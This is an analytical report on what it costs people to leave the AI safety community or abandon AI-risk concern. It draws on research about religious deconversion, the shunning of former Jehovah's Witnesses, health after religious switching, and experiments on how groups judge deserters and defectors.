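# Abandoning concern about AI risk: what leaving costs and whether the costs hide changes of mind

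## Who abandons AI risk concern, and what counts as a cost of leaving?

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that preventing this deserves high priority. Some people have dropped the belief. Others still hold it but have taken jobs at the companies building advanced AI, and a few have broken with fellow believers they thought weren't worried enough. These departures matter to outsiders as well as friends, because legislators, journalists and donors judge the danger partly by how many informed people seem to believe in it. If doubters keep quiet for fear of losing friends or income, outsiders will misjudge how many believers there are.

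The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders, advocates and forum users who organise around concern about AI risk. It keeps no membership roll, but perhaps 1,100 people worked in the field full time in 2025, a little over half of them on technical research. The community overlaps with two movements, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalists. Effective altruists try to find and do what helps others most, and they supply much of the field's money and many of its people. The rationalist movement formed around the LessWrong forum, and its members care above all about reasoning well, which led many of them to worry about AI risk. Many people belong to all three groups, though some safety researchers want nothing to do with either movement.

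Members distinguish capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, for instance through better training methods, from safety work, which tries to keep powerful systems from doing catastrophic harm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, distinguishes "safety progress", learning how to make advanced systems safe, from "capability restraint", slowing or halting their development. In practice, the same work can serve both safety and capabilities. A test of how well a model does office work is equally useful to a forecaster who fears AI and a company that wants its next model to score higher. The frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models, employ people to do both kinds of work.

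### Belief, work and community

A leaver is anyone who gives up the belief in AI risk, the work on it or the community around it, for any reason and however quietly. A person need not give up all three at once, and researchers on religion noticed the same thing about churches decades ago. *Disaffiliation* (Brinkerhoff and Burke, 1980) classifies religious leavers by two separate variables, "loss of religiosity" and "abandonment of communal identity". *Deconversion* (Streib, 2012) lists five elements: the loss of particular religious experiences, intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering, and withdrawal from the community.

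Survey figures in Streib's chapter give some idea of how often people's beliefs don't match their religious affiliation. In 2008, 46.7% of Americans who had ended their childhood affiliation without taking up another still called themselves spiritual. In Germany the figure was 16.7%. "Spiritual" is a vague word, and some of these people may have kept little of their old beliefs. The mismatch also occurs among members, as the 55.1% of Germans whom Streib placed in religious organisations included 10.6% who were atheists.

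Work should be a separate category of cost because many active members of the AI safety community, unlike most churchgoers, earn their living from the community they would be leaving.

Jaime Sevilla is an example of a sceptic who stayed. He co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, to gather evidence on AI and its risks. As the evidence came in, he grew more sceptical of the danger and came to favour faster development on balance. But he remained at the institute in 2025 when three colleagues left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. He also gave up only some of his concern. He had little fear of a violent AI takeover, but he still worried about concentrated power and about humanity gradually losing its influence.

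Carlsmith changed employers but remained concerned about AI risk. In November 2025, after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* profile, he now works on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. In the announcement, he gave AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future and said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He regards the new job as safety work, but some critics disagree because they hold that anyone who helps a frontier lab helps it build more powerful systems.

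Holly Elmore, who campaigns with PauseAI for a halt to frontier AI development, still believes in AI risk and works on it, but she has broken with effective altruism because so many of its members stay on good terms with the labs. Her departure is close to what Streib calls "oppositional exit", in which people move to a religious group in sharper conflict with the society around it, except that Streib's leavers also adopt new beliefs.

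One kind of exit can lead to another. Carlsmith concedes that a company may act as an echo chamber and change the views of those who join it. He plans to stay in touch with people who think differently, but declines to promise that his opinions will never move towards those of his new colleagues. The order could also be reversed. A researcher might lose conviction first, then let a grant run out and notice a year later that the invitations have stopped. Streib counts complete withdrawal from participation as leaving even without a formal resignation, and this community has no formal membership to resign. Such a researcher will probably never write a post about leaving, so the known cases lean heavily towards people who like to explain themselves in public.

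### Penalties and lapsed benefits

An exit cost is anything a person loses by leaving, such as friends, income, reputation or housing. The term counts losses without subtracting gains, so someone who leaves a charity for a much higher salary at a lab may be much better off overall and still have an exit cost if they lose a circle of friends.

Some of these losses are penalties that other people impose on someone for leaving. A funder might warn colleagues against the leaver, or housemates might ask him to move out. Other losses are benefits that lapse without anyone punishing him, as when a grant for safety research ends because the research has stopped. To tell the two apart, it helps to imagine a colleague who quits on the same day to look after a sick parent, with beliefs unchanged. Anything that colleague would also lose is a lapsed benefit, while a loss that only the sceptic or the lab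 recruit would suffer may well be a penalty.

Lost friendships are hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Freedom of Association* describes friendship as resting on a mutual desire to spend time together, which nobody can demand of anyone else. If two people met over a research project and drift apart once it ends, neither has done anything to the other. A friend who breaks off contact on hearing about the leaver's new job has acted deliberately, and the leaver will surely feel it as a penalty, but the friend is only using the same freedom to choose company that the leaver used in going. The entry treats exclusion as more troubling when it deprives someone of goods that have little to do with companionship, such as schooling or employment. By that standard, a blacklist among employers should be judged differently from a withdrawn dinner invitation, even if losing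 the invitation hurts more.

Philosophers also disagree about how high the cost can be before a person is no longer free to leave. On Chandran Kukathas's view, as the encyclopedia entry presents it, people who stay are free as long as nobody physically restrains them, however high the cost of leaving. William Galston says they must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be psychologically independent, and be fit to take part in another way of life. A machine-learning researcher in the AI safety community would normally meet Galston's conditions, since other employers want the same skills. Someone who has only ever worked as an organiser for the movement would find them harder to meet. However, even a cost too small to stop anyone from leaving may be enough to make a person keep a doubt private.

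The old community does not impose all the costs of leaving. Streib's element of emotional suffering includes grief, guilt and loneliness, and a person who stops believing that his work might save the world can lose his sense of purpose. A new employer may also impose restrictions. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there, though he may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

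### Exit, voice and silence

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman names two active responses to discontent with an organisation. Members can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he calls voice. His earlier book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, also describes loyalty, the attachment that makes discontented members put off leaving and try complaint first. Leaders can learn from a departure that something is wrong, but not what it is. They learn more from a complaint, but complaining takes effort and only works if someone listens. Where leaving is easy, the most articulate critics may go before they have changed anything. Making it harder to leave keeps them in, but also weakens their threat to leave.

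Hirschman was writing about active responses, so his pair of exit and voice leaves out the member who neither leaves nor speaks up. In the AI safety community, that could be someone who has come to doubt the arguments for catastrophic risk while living on a grant to reduce it. The scheme also assumes discontent, which does not fit everyone who leaves. Carlsmith's farewell to Open Philanthropy, for example, was full of gratitude. *Freedom of Association* draws on the political theorist Susan Moller Okin, who would have us ask whether women in restrictive families and cultures have a real say within the group as well as whether they can leave. By the same reasoning, how the AI safety community treats sceptics who stay is at least as informative as how it treats those who leave.

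### Why few leavers are apostates

"Apostate", an everyday word for someone who abandons a cause, is mostly the wrong word for people who abandon concern about AI risk. The sociologist David Bromley reserved it for one of three roles in contested departures, and tied each role to the organisation's standing in society. *Ex-Mormon Narratives and Pastoral Apologetics*, a 2013 article on former Latter-day Saints, sets out the scheme. People whose departure from a trusted organisation, such as a college or a mainline church, is contested are typically defectors. They settle the terms quietly with those inside, often after trying to recommit, and then look for a new social circle. An organisation with rivals as well as allies, such as a business, tends to produce whistleblowers, who take evidence of specific wrongdoing to an outside regulator and often want to remain members. Apostates leave organisations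 that opponents have managed to brand as dangerous. They join those opponents, commonly with a story of innocent recruitment, manipulation and escape.

It is not obvious which kind of organisation the AI safety community resembles. The article on Mormonism argues that the answer can vary with the audience, since the same church looks ordinary to some parts of society and threatening to others. Opinion of the AI safety community is similarly divided. Frontier labs recruit from it, while people who want AI to advance as fast as possible see it as a menace and would welcome a former insider with a story of capture and escape.

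Such stories are probably rare, because most departures from any group involve no contest. The Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne uses the term "ordinary leave-takers" for people who lose interest, move on and remember both good and bad. In 1999 he surveyed former members of New Acropolis, an esoteric movement, in France. Of the 120 who replied, 71.6% were ordinary leave-takers, 16.7% were defectors and 11.7%, or about 14 people, were apostates. The survey covers one small group, and only those who chose to reply. Introvigne is also a partisan in the dispute, and uses the numbers to argue that the press gives hostile ex-members too much weight. *Moving Out*, by Chryssides, also treats the "career apostate" as only one of several types of former member.

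In this report, "apostate" means someone who publicly opposes a group they have left. Sevilla never left his institute, and Carlsmith still holds the community's central belief. Elmore comes closest because she publicly opposes effective altruism, but she objects that its members fail to act on a belief she shares with them. The word is also accusatory, and the article on former Latter-day Saints expresses hesitation about applying it even to people who fit the sociological definition, because of what it means inside their old church.

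### Belief, conduct or obligation?

Community members who criticise a leaver may be objecting to a belief, to conduct they think dangerous, or to a broken obligation. An objection to belief would apply equally to a sceptic who left to teach in a primary school. An objection to conduct would apply even to a firm believer who took the leaver's new job. Most of the objections Carlsmith answers in his announcement are of this kind: that Anthropic speeds up the race to build dangerous systems, that it already absorbs too much of the field's talent, and that his presence will win the company trust it has not earned. Someone who agreed with him about every risk could still raise all of them. An objection about obligation requires a promise or an understanding, for example with donors who gave money for safety research, and would apply equally to someone who broke that promise in order to slow AI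 down.

Real disputes mix objections to what a leaver does with objections to what he believes, and both sides have reasons to blur the two. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will see a prominent sceptic who talks a legislature out of regulating it as having done something dangerous merely by arguing, so an objection to conduct can extend to speech. A leaver can gain sympathy by presenting criticism of his job as intolerance of his opinion. The difference matters most to people who have not left. A doubter at a safety organisation can say so and expect to keep his friends if the community penalises only work that speeds up AI, but he has a reason to stay silent if it also penalises doubt.

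## What happens to people who leave high-commitment groups?

The known departures from the AI safety community are too few and too varied to show what usually happens to people who leave. Decades of research on people who left religions, marriages and professions give a better idea of what a doubter in AI safety might expect. However, most research on outcomes concerns religions, some of them far stricter than any research community, and much of it relies on people who still think of themselves as former members.

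### Becoming an ex

The best-known account of leaving is *Becoming an Ex* (1988), by the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former Catholic nun. She drew on interviews with 185 people who had given up a role that mattered to them, including former nuns, doctors and police officers, divorced and retired people, ex-convicts, and mothers without custody of their children. She called what they had all gone through "role exit", the process of giving up a role central to one's identity and becoming an "ex". It begins with doubts about the role. The person then looks for alternatives, until a turning point triggers the decision to leave. Finally, they create an identity as an ex, which has to include who they used to be.

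The mix of roles in Ebaugh's book makes it useful for thinking about AI safety, because a researcher who quits the field gives up an occupation, as the doctors did, and perhaps also something closer to a nun's vocation.

Interviews with former Jehovah's Witnesses describe in detail what moves people from one stage to the next. The Witnesses are a Christian group with more than eight million members, who believe that Armageddon is imminent and that the faithful among them will survive it. Elders can expel a member who breaks the moral code. Other Witnesses, including the member's family, then stop speaking to him.

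First doubts rarely have a single cause. In *Understanding Deconversion*, Murphy (2026) analysed interviews with 20 former Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain and found that intellectual doubts, social experiences and conflicts of identity had built up together, usually slowly and painfully. In *Leaving Religion*, LeCount (2017) collected 610 survey answers and 17 interviews from people who had left various religions, and lists logic and religious rules among their main reasons for leaving. Doubts can last for years before someone leaves. In *Grieving the Living*, Ransom, Monk and Heim (2021) interviewed six British former Witnesses, including a convert of retirement age they call Jo. She had believed that the world would end in 1975 and grew suspicious when it didn't, but she stayed for another 18 years. By the time she left, she had also decided that there was no love in her congregation.

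People look for alternatives partly to find out whether they could live with them. Eric, one of 21 shunned Jehovah's Witnesses interviewed for *Coping After Shunning* (Grendele, Bapir-Tardy and Flax, 2026), spent six months checking criticisms of the organisation. He hoped to refute them, because his family's way of life depended on whether they were true, but he couldn't. Others try out a new setting before they give up the old one. Ebaugh thought that people who adopt the values of a new role before entering it settle into it sooner.

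Other people's reactions can push a doubter in either direction. The turning point for Sue, another of the six, came when she learned that the elders meant to expel her for going to a different church, and she resigned first. But shunning delayed Claire's final exit by years. The elders expelled her at 15, but she knew nobody outside the faith, so she returned and had to sit at the back of the hall while everyone ignored her. John, who stopped attending together with his mother and brother, thought their support for one another had made the whole process easier.

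The old identity can persist long after someone leaves. Emma, another of the 21, turned to drugs and casual sex after leaving but still believed everything the Witnesses had taught her, and she blamed the resulting guilt for her breakdown. Tom watched strangers for hours to work out how people outside were supposed to behave. Another former member went back to the households where he had preached to apologise. Even people who now oppose the group may still organise much of their lives around it.

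Ebaugh's sequence does not fit every exit. She studied voluntary exits. In *Role exit from home to homeless*, Breese and Feltey had to reorder her stages to fit women who had lost their homes. *Coming out straight*, based on interviews with 11 people who had taken up a heterosexual identity after a gay, lesbian or queer one, found that their experiences did not follow her stages at all. Grendele and colleagues likewise describe recovery from shunning as a continuum on which people move back and forth. The stages are best read as problems that most leavers have to solve, not necessarily in her order.

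### Health after leaving

The standard study of health and strict religion is *High-cost religion, religious switching, and health*, by Scheitle and Adamczyk (2010). Researchers call a group "high-cost" if it keeps its members apart from others in belief, social life and culture, as the Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses do. The study used the General Social Survey, in which Americans rate their own health, and linked leaving such a group to poorer health. Reini, Kolk and Saarela (2025) point out in *Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood* that this link has two possible explanations. Leavers may lose the support that had kept them well, or people in poor health may drop out because they find it hard to keep up with a demanding group.

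Reini and colleagues had much better data for sorting out the order of events. They used official registers of religious affiliation and sickness allowance to follow all 1,060,280 people born in Finland between 1986 and 2003 from the age of 18. The state pays this allowance when a doctor certifies that someone will be unfit for work for at least twelve days, and the records include the diagnosis, so the researchers could identify first claims for mental disorders. The table gives the rate of such claims relative to Lutherans who had not switched. The right-hand column compares full siblings, which removes the effect of what they share, and also adjusts for factors such as education and family situation.

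| Religion at 17 and afterwards | Unadjusted | Siblings compared, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Lutheran, no switch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No religion, no switch | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Other religion, no switch | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Lutheran, then none | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Other religion, then none | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| Lutheran, then other religion | 2.18 | 1.72 |
| None, then Lutheran | 1.53 | 1.35 |

The Lutheran church asks little of its members, but people who left it for no religion were 54% more likely than those who stayed to start claiming in a given period. Leaving may not be the cause, because people who had never belonged to any religion had almost as high a rate, and in the sibling comparison their rate was no lower than the leavers'. People who joined the church as adults also had a raised rate, though joining should have brought them the support that leavers lose.

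The timing casts further doubt on leaving as the main cause. In another analysis, limited to people who switched, the researchers compared each year with the year of the switch. For those who went from Lutheran to no religion, the odds of receiving the allowance were 14% to 63% lower in the years before and 7% to 15% higher in the years after, so most of the deterioration came before the switch. Reini and colleagues suggest that a build-up of difficult events may lead to both illness and a change of religion, and they think cause and effect probably run in both directions. The figures show no recovery after the switch, since claims stayed high.

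The effect of strictness is harder to assess from these data. Leavers from the minority religions had a rate about 44% above that of people who stayed in them, or 32% in the sibling comparison, which is no worse than the gap between ex-Lutherans and Lutherans. This need not contradict the American finding, because "other religion" combines dozens of denominations, and a severe effect in a few strict ones could easily disappear in the average. The allowance also covers only fairly serious illness, so someone who is merely lonely for two years does not appear in the figures.

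### Losses from shunning and losses without it

The interviews are more informative about loneliness. Formal shunning is a penalty, and Jo's case shows its effect almost in isolation. After she left in 1993, she stayed in touch for 18 years with her son, who was still a Witness. In 2011 he, his wife and their children did not come to a dinner she had cooked, and six years later she still had not seen him. She had long since replaced the meetings and the beliefs, so neither can account for the loss she felt when her son cut contact. Sue and another interviewee, Joanne, each compared shunning to a plane crash that had killed everyone they knew, except that the dead were getting on with their lives. Luther (2022) interviewed ten former members for *What Happens to Those Who Exit Jehovah's Witnesses* and reports lasting harm to their mental health and job prospects.

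Sue also lost her way of judging herself, which her family's kindness could not have preserved. As a Witness she had gone by the hours she spent preaching and how often she answered questions at meetings. Without that measure she could not tell whether she was doing well, and she asked herself who she was. Polish teenagers who lost their Catholic faith describe similar losses, though their families were under no rule to shun them. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* describes young people who feared hell, mourned beliefs that had comforted them, and worried about what others would think if they left. That worry is itself a burden, and it can last for years even if no one ever rejects them.

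Lost routine matters too. Reini and colleagues describe earlier American research, also based on the General Social Survey, in which less frequent church attendance accounted for the poorer health and lower well-being of people who had left religion. The link was strongest among evangelical Protestants and Catholics and absent among mainline Protestants. People who attended less often presumably saw less of the acquaintances they used to meet there without making an effort. They could lose this contact even if nobody punished them for leaving.

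How badly a loss hurts depends on what a person has left. John lost his father, sister, grandparents and most of his wider family, yet he adjusted comparatively well. He had chosen to leave, and he still had his mother and brother. Converts generally found leaving easier than people raised in the faith because they had an earlier self to return to. Jo had been a senior nurse throughout and said she felt valued at work. Sophie, who had converted at university, is an important exception among the six people. The elders expelled her for exposing domestic violence, and the injustice put her in hospital with a psychotic episode.

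Ransom and colleagues concluded that expulsion does more damage than a voluntary exit. *Life After Social Death* (2020), a larger survey by the same research group, found that among 554 former Jehovah's Witnesses, those who had left voluntarily described more ostracism than those whom the elders had expelled. These findings could both be true, because more ostracism need not mean more harm. A congregation may treat an expelled member as a sinner who can still repent, and someone who resigns as having rejected the congregation outright, but the person who resigns has had time to prepare. *Leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses* (2022), a doctoral thesis from the same university, found that expelled members' strong attachment to the group made it harder for them to cope with losing friends and family.

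Leaving quietly offers only partial protection. Some Witnesses "fade", meaning they stop attending and preaching without resigning. This was a popular way to leave because it avoided the official sanction, but faders now report being shunned too. If that can happen in an organisation with written rules about whom to avoid, people who quietly leave a group without such rules cannot count on going unnoticed.

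### What leavers gain

Most of the 21 people in *Coping After Shunning* eventually rebuilt their lives, and many valued the change. Jacob described life with the Witnesses as tunnel vision and said his outlook was now much wider. He has since spent some 20 years helping others who leave. John went to two universities, joined committees and found he could finally say what he thought. He also got on better with the relatives who had left with him. *You're going to go into some really dark, dark places* (Grendele, Flax and Bapir-Tardy, 2023), an earlier article on the same interviews, also describes both the losses and the rebuilding of a sense of self.

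Gains and losses may arrive at different times. Joanne felt relieved when the elders expelled her, because the pressure to live up to the rules had become too much. Claire felt joy at being able to do what the faith had forbidden. Both were later desperately lonely. A survey might have found them happy to be out a month after they left but in great distress a year later. Murphy, Holt and colleagues (2025) also interviewed 20 former Witnesses in Britain for *Piecing everything together again*. They found that new identities and friendships came slowly, but that people with enough support could end up stronger.

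### Who ends up in the studies

Researchers found almost all these interviewees through places where ex-members gather. Grendele and colleagues advertised on Reddit and Facebook pages for former Witnesses. Ransom and colleagues found four of their six interviewees on relevant Facebook forums, and the other two were acquaintances of the interviewer, herself a former Witness. The 554 survey respondents came through online support networks. Eshun, Agyekum and Asamoah (2025), in *Listening to the Voices of the Shunned*, found 19 former Witnesses in Ghana through snowball sampling, in which participants help to find others. Murphy and colleagues worked with Faith to Faithless, a support programme for people leaving strict religions. In *Groundbreaking study exposes hidden struggles of ex-Jehovah's Witnesses in the UK* (2025), Humanists UK, the charity that runs the programme, used the results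 to call for public funding of such services.

These recruitment methods are sensible ways to find people who need help, but poor ways to find out how the average leaver is doing. Someone who drifted off at 22, moved to another city and seldom thinks about the Witnesses has no reason to join a forum for ex-Witnesses, and after a while neither does someone who has recovered. Samuel, one of the 21, advised other leavers to dwell on the experience for a little while and then move on. People who take his advice will be missing from later studies that recruit this way, as will those who went back to the faith. Recruiting in online support groups probably also exaggerates the groups' value, because researchers don't hear from people who tried one and found it useless.

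The bias may also make leaving look better than it is. Claire's son killed himself after his own expulsion, and she believes the shunning contributed. Interview studies cannot include people who have died, and others may be too unwell to take part.

Memory can also distort these accounts, because ex-members describe the past from the viewpoint they hold now. Joanne was a firm believer when the elders expelled her and at first planned to return, but she hated the religion by the time she was interviewed about her life in it. Claire said that she could trace everything bad in her life to her involvement with the Witnesses. She may be right about much of it, but someone who has reached that conclusion will remember the past differently from someone still deciding whether to stay. Ransom and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight shaped the accounts they collected, and that talking to a fellow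 ex-Witness may have shaped them too. These problems are no reason to doubt that Jo's son stopped visiting, but they are a reason to be careful with claims about causes and estimates of how common such stories are.

The Finnish registers avoid most of these difficulties because they count everyone who changed affiliation, including people who resigned without much thought and never called themselves ex-members. But they too miss people who stop believing without resigning, and Finland has many church members who don't believe.

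### Applying this to a group without membership

Some of these findings should carry over to AI safety. Doubts will probably build up over years from several sources, so a single failed forecast about AI is unlikely to make most people leave the field. A researcher who has judged his career by how much he reduces the risk of catastrophe will lose that standard if he stops believing in the risk, however kind his colleagues are. He will also see less of people he knows only from the office or conferences. Someone who chooses when to leave, and has friends or a profession elsewhere, should do better than someone whose grant runs out before he has decided what he thinks.

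Most people also come to AI safety as students or adults who already have friends, skills and opinions, which makes them more like Jo than Sue. A person who joined at 19 and has since lived and worked with other members may have less of an earlier self to fall back on, but he probably still has parents and siblings who never belonged.

The worst harms in the interviews should not carry over to people who leave the AI safety community, because those harms depended on an organisation that could order a mother to stop speaking to her daughter. The AI safety community has no elders and no procedure for expulsion. Each friend or colleague decides how to treat a leaver, so reactions ought to vary much more, and if some people cut him off, others can still see him without breaking any rule. One interviewee described a friend who ran wild after leaving because she was sure that God would destroy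 her at Armageddon anyway. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would not spare the people who had worked to prevent it, so someone who leaves while still half believing might feel guilty about not helping, but he has not given up a promise of personal safety.

One drawback of informality is that a former safety researcher may not be able to tell whether old friends disapprove of him, have nothing to talk to him about any more, or are busy, whereas a shunned Jehovah's Witness knows why friends have stopped calling. People still inside who are wondering whether to speak up will find his example just as hard to interpret.

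## Why do groups punish members who leave?

People often turn on those who leave their group, even without written rules about shunning like those of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Politicians who change parties usually meet this hostility quickly. Psychologists explain it by the harm a leaver does to the group's image and to its chances against rivals. Economists ask how members can stop others from benefiting without helping with the work that keeps the group going. Both accounts imply that leaving can hurt those who stay, but they differ on which leavers will attract the most anger.

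### The black sheep effect

In 1988 the psychologist José Marques and his colleagues asked Belgian students to judge likeable and unlikeable students, some Belgian and some North African. The participants preferred the likeable Belgians to the likeable North Africans, but they rated the unlikeable Belgians below the unlikeable North Africans. Psychologists call this tendency to judge a deviant member of one's own group more harshly than an outsider who behaves the same way the black sheep effect. On Marques's account, people take pride in their groups, so a badly behaved member threatens something they value, and they disown him by judging him harshly. Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023) trace the harshness to worry about whether the group will hold together. They found the effect stronger for moral offences than for weak or non-moral ones.

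The black sheep effect does not appear everywhere. Bettencourt (2015) tested the theory behind it and two others using 1,153 effect sizes from 201 studies. According to the second theory, people have a cruder picture of outsiders than of their own group, so a single good or bad fact about an outsider changes their opinion more. In an experiment that supports this theory, white participants rated a strong black applicant to law school above an identical white one and a weak black applicant below his white counterpart, which is the reverse of the black sheep effect. According to the third, people react most strongly to anyone who defies a stereotype, whatever group that person belongs to. The meta-analysis found considerable support for all three theories, but also conditions that limited each.

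Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023) pose a more serious challenge in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*. They note that many of the classic experiments were very small, including one that divided 37 people among four conditions. Their own six experiments had 1,132 participants in France and the United States. Americans read about a brawl started by either American or foreign basketball fans, and French participants read about a homophobic or dogmatic person who did or did not share their age group or nationality. The average difference between judgements of insiders and outsiders was -0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.06. The interval looks too narrow for 1,132 people, probably because the analysis counted several answers from the same person separately, but even an interval twice as wide would allow only a small effect.

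Bonetto and colleagues did not test the whole black sheep pattern, because they left out well-behaved members. Their deviants also did little harm to the participants' goals. A French student loses nothing when another French student turns out to be dogmatic, whereas someone who leaves a joint project can set back the people still working on it.

### Deserters and defectors

The most relevant experiments on leaving itself are in *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition* (Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues, 2014), which distinguishes deserters, who simply leave, from defectors, who leave to join a competing group.

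In the first experiment, the researchers told 45 university students that their taste in paintings made them either "spherical" or "squared" viewers, but assigned the labels at random. Each student then watched four people in a chat room try to solve a logic puzzle. Near the end, one of the four said he was leaving to work with the other group, and another said he was staying. The students rated both on traits such as likeable, generous, devious and selfish, and these ratings were combined into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores more favourable. Defectors scored 3.13 if they came from the student's own group and 3.66 if they came from the other group. Members who stayed scored 5.38 if they were in the student's own group and 4.51 if they were in the other. This is the full black sheep pattern, and the interaction was large (η² = 0.21, where η² is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained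 variation in the ratings that a factor accounts for). The difference between the two kinds of defector was a much smaller effect (η² = 0.09) and only just statistically significant.

The next two experiments added deserters. One used a similar chat room with 100 people in India. In the other, 80 Americans named a real group they cared about, such as a sports team, a party or a company, and its main rival, then imagined a member leaving their group days before a decisive contest. The researchers excluded 25 people from the first experiment and seven from the second for misremembering whether the leaver had joined the other side.

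| Group being judged | Deserter | Loyal member in same scenario | Defector | Loyal member in same scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, own group | 3.97 | 5.61 | 3.22 | 5.74 |
| India, other group | 3.53 | 5.62 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| US, own group | 4.73 | 5.89 | 3.26 | 6.14 |
| US, rival group | 4.15 | 4.30 | 4.56 | 4.82 |

In both experiments, participants rated defectors from their own group, who had joined a competing group, lower than deserters, who had only left (η² = 0.07 in India and 0.14 in the US). They also rated their own group's defectors lower than the other group's, a black sheep effect that did not appear for deserters.

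Deserters were still blamed. They scored 1.64 points below the loyal member of the same group in India and 1.16 points below in the US, while defectors scored 2.52 and 2.88 points below. By this rough comparison, leaving accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in a defector's reputation in India and two-fifths in the US, and joining the rival accounts for the rest. Desertion may have looked worse than usual because people in both experiments left when their group most needed them.

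The leaver's standing in the group also matters. In *Membership status and subjective group dynamics*, Pinto, Marques and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments, with 50, 95 and 75 participants, on members who took a deviant position on an issue that mattered to the group. Participants were hardest on full members and wanted to punish them, while they wanted to teach new members to know better.

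In the unpublished draft *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, Van Vugt and Chang (2005) studied members who mattered more to their group because they had more to contribute. In the first of three experiments with 60 students each, groups of four played an investment game. One member had 40 pence to invest, two had 30 and one had 20. If the group fund reached £1, the experimenters doubled it and shared it equally. A computer then offered either the richest or the poorest member a more profitable game to play alone. On a nine-point scale of trustworthiness, the richest member scored 6.43 for staying and 3.33 for leaving, while the poorest scored 5.27 for staying and 4.60 for leaving.

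After the richest member left, the others gave an average of only 12 of their 30 pence to the fund, and 96% chose to leave when they could. After the poorest left, they gave an average of 27 pence, and 47% chose to leave. Van Vugt and Chang suggest that people imitate important members, but the arithmetic of the game offers a simpler explanation. Without the richest member, the other three had 80 pence between them and could not reach £1. Without the poorest, they had exactly £1 and could reach it only by giving everything. The second experiment has the same feature. These students may have resented the damage to their prospects rather than the leaver's status itself.

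In the last experiment, students could pay to punish the person who had left, losing a penny for each penny they took from him. When he had been an important member, they spent an average of 52 pence out of a possible £3. The standard deviation was 87 pence, so many probably spent little or nothing while a few spent a lot. Students clearly punished leavers more than stayers, but the evidence that they punished important leavers the most was weak (p < 0.09).

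### Why a group might want membership to be costly

In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) asked why religious groups with strange rules about dress, food or company do so well, when one would expect people to prefer the same religion without them. His answer does not depend on any special religious motive.

He observes that what members get out of a congregation depends on what the others put in. A service is better when the pews are full and people sing. Members are therefore tempted to enjoy the singing and leave the work to others, and each of these free riders reduces what the rest receive. Leaders can't easily measure a member's enthusiasm, but they can see whether he wears the required clothes. A rule that makes members look odd outside the group puts off people who have a lot to lose there and meant to contribute little. It also makes outside activities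 less rewarding for those who do join, so they give more of their time to the group.

A pure cost can leave members better off. Suppose five people each have ten spare hours a week. An hour spent on outside interests is worth 1 point to the person who spends it, and an hour given to the group is worth 0.4 points to each of the five, including the person who gives it.

- If everyone gives all ten hours, each receives 50 × 0.4 = 20 points.
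- If one person gives nothing, he receives 16 points from the others' work and 10 from his own hours, which makes 26. The other four get 16 each.
- All five face the same temptation, so each keeps his hours and ends up with 10.

Now the group adopts a rule that cuts the value of an outside hour to 0.3 points, perhaps by requiring members to dress in a way that makes strangers avoid them. An hour given to the group still returns 0.4 points to the giver, so giving is now the better choice. Everyone gives ten hours, and each member receives 20 points. A free rider would get 16 points from the others' hours and 3 from ten hours spent outside, for a total of 19.

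The rule also keeps out people who would join without contributing. Suppose someone has a very rewarding life outside the group, where his hours are worth 3 points each, so that he has 30 points if he doesn't join. Without the rule, he could join four others who were already giving all their time, contribute nothing, and have 46 points. With the rule, his outside hours would be worth only 0.9 points each. Joining would then leave him with 25 points, 16 from the group and 9 from his outside hours, so he stays away.

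Later experimenters tested the idea with a game in which people chose which group to join and then decided how much money to contribute (Oxford University Press, 2013). In "high sacrifice" groups, each dollar a person kept paid only 55 cents. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and the people who joined had less reason to hold money back.

### How a cost of membership becomes a cost of leaving

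In Iannaccone's model, the sacrifice is a condition of belonging, so in principle someone who leaves can stop making it. He can change his clothes and go back to his old interests. In the example, a member who leaves after a week goes from 20 points to 10. He loses the benefits of the group, but each of his outside hours is worth a full point again.

After ten years in the group, a member may have stopped seeing his old friends, and his professional skills may be out of date. If an hour spent outside the group is now worth only 0.4 points to him instead of 1, the ten hours he would gain by leaving are worth 4 points instead of 10. His exit cost has then risen from 10 to 16, although nobody has penalised him.

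This can change whether a doubter leaves. Suppose he loses his faith, and membership is now worth only 8 points to him. He would leave if his outside life were intact, because it would be worth 10 points, but he stays because it is now worth only 4. The loss would shrink as he made new friends, but it would be largest right after he left. Other members will see him at every meeting and may reasonably assume that he still believes.

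### Testing the explanations against each other

The economic model explains why members should regret losing a hard worker. In the example, each of the other four loses 4 points a week when one leaves. They lose nothing when a free rider leaves, and it makes no difference to them where a leaver goes next. But participants judged Travaglino and colleagues' defectors more harshly than the deserters, even though both had deprived their groups of exactly the same help. In the chat-room experiments, the participants were also only observing, so they had no work or money at stake. Anger at leavers therefore can't be only about lost contributions. An economist could reply that joining a rival does further damage, which is true, but then the model has to include competition between groups as well as free riding within one.

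Concern for the group's image alone doesn't explain the results any better. It implies that groups would be especially harsh on any member who embarrassed them, and Bonetto and colleagues found no sign of that. Together, the experiments fit best with the view that people are angriest at members who undermine what the group is trying to do, above all by helping its opponents. This conclusion is tentative because the studies also differ in size, country and method.

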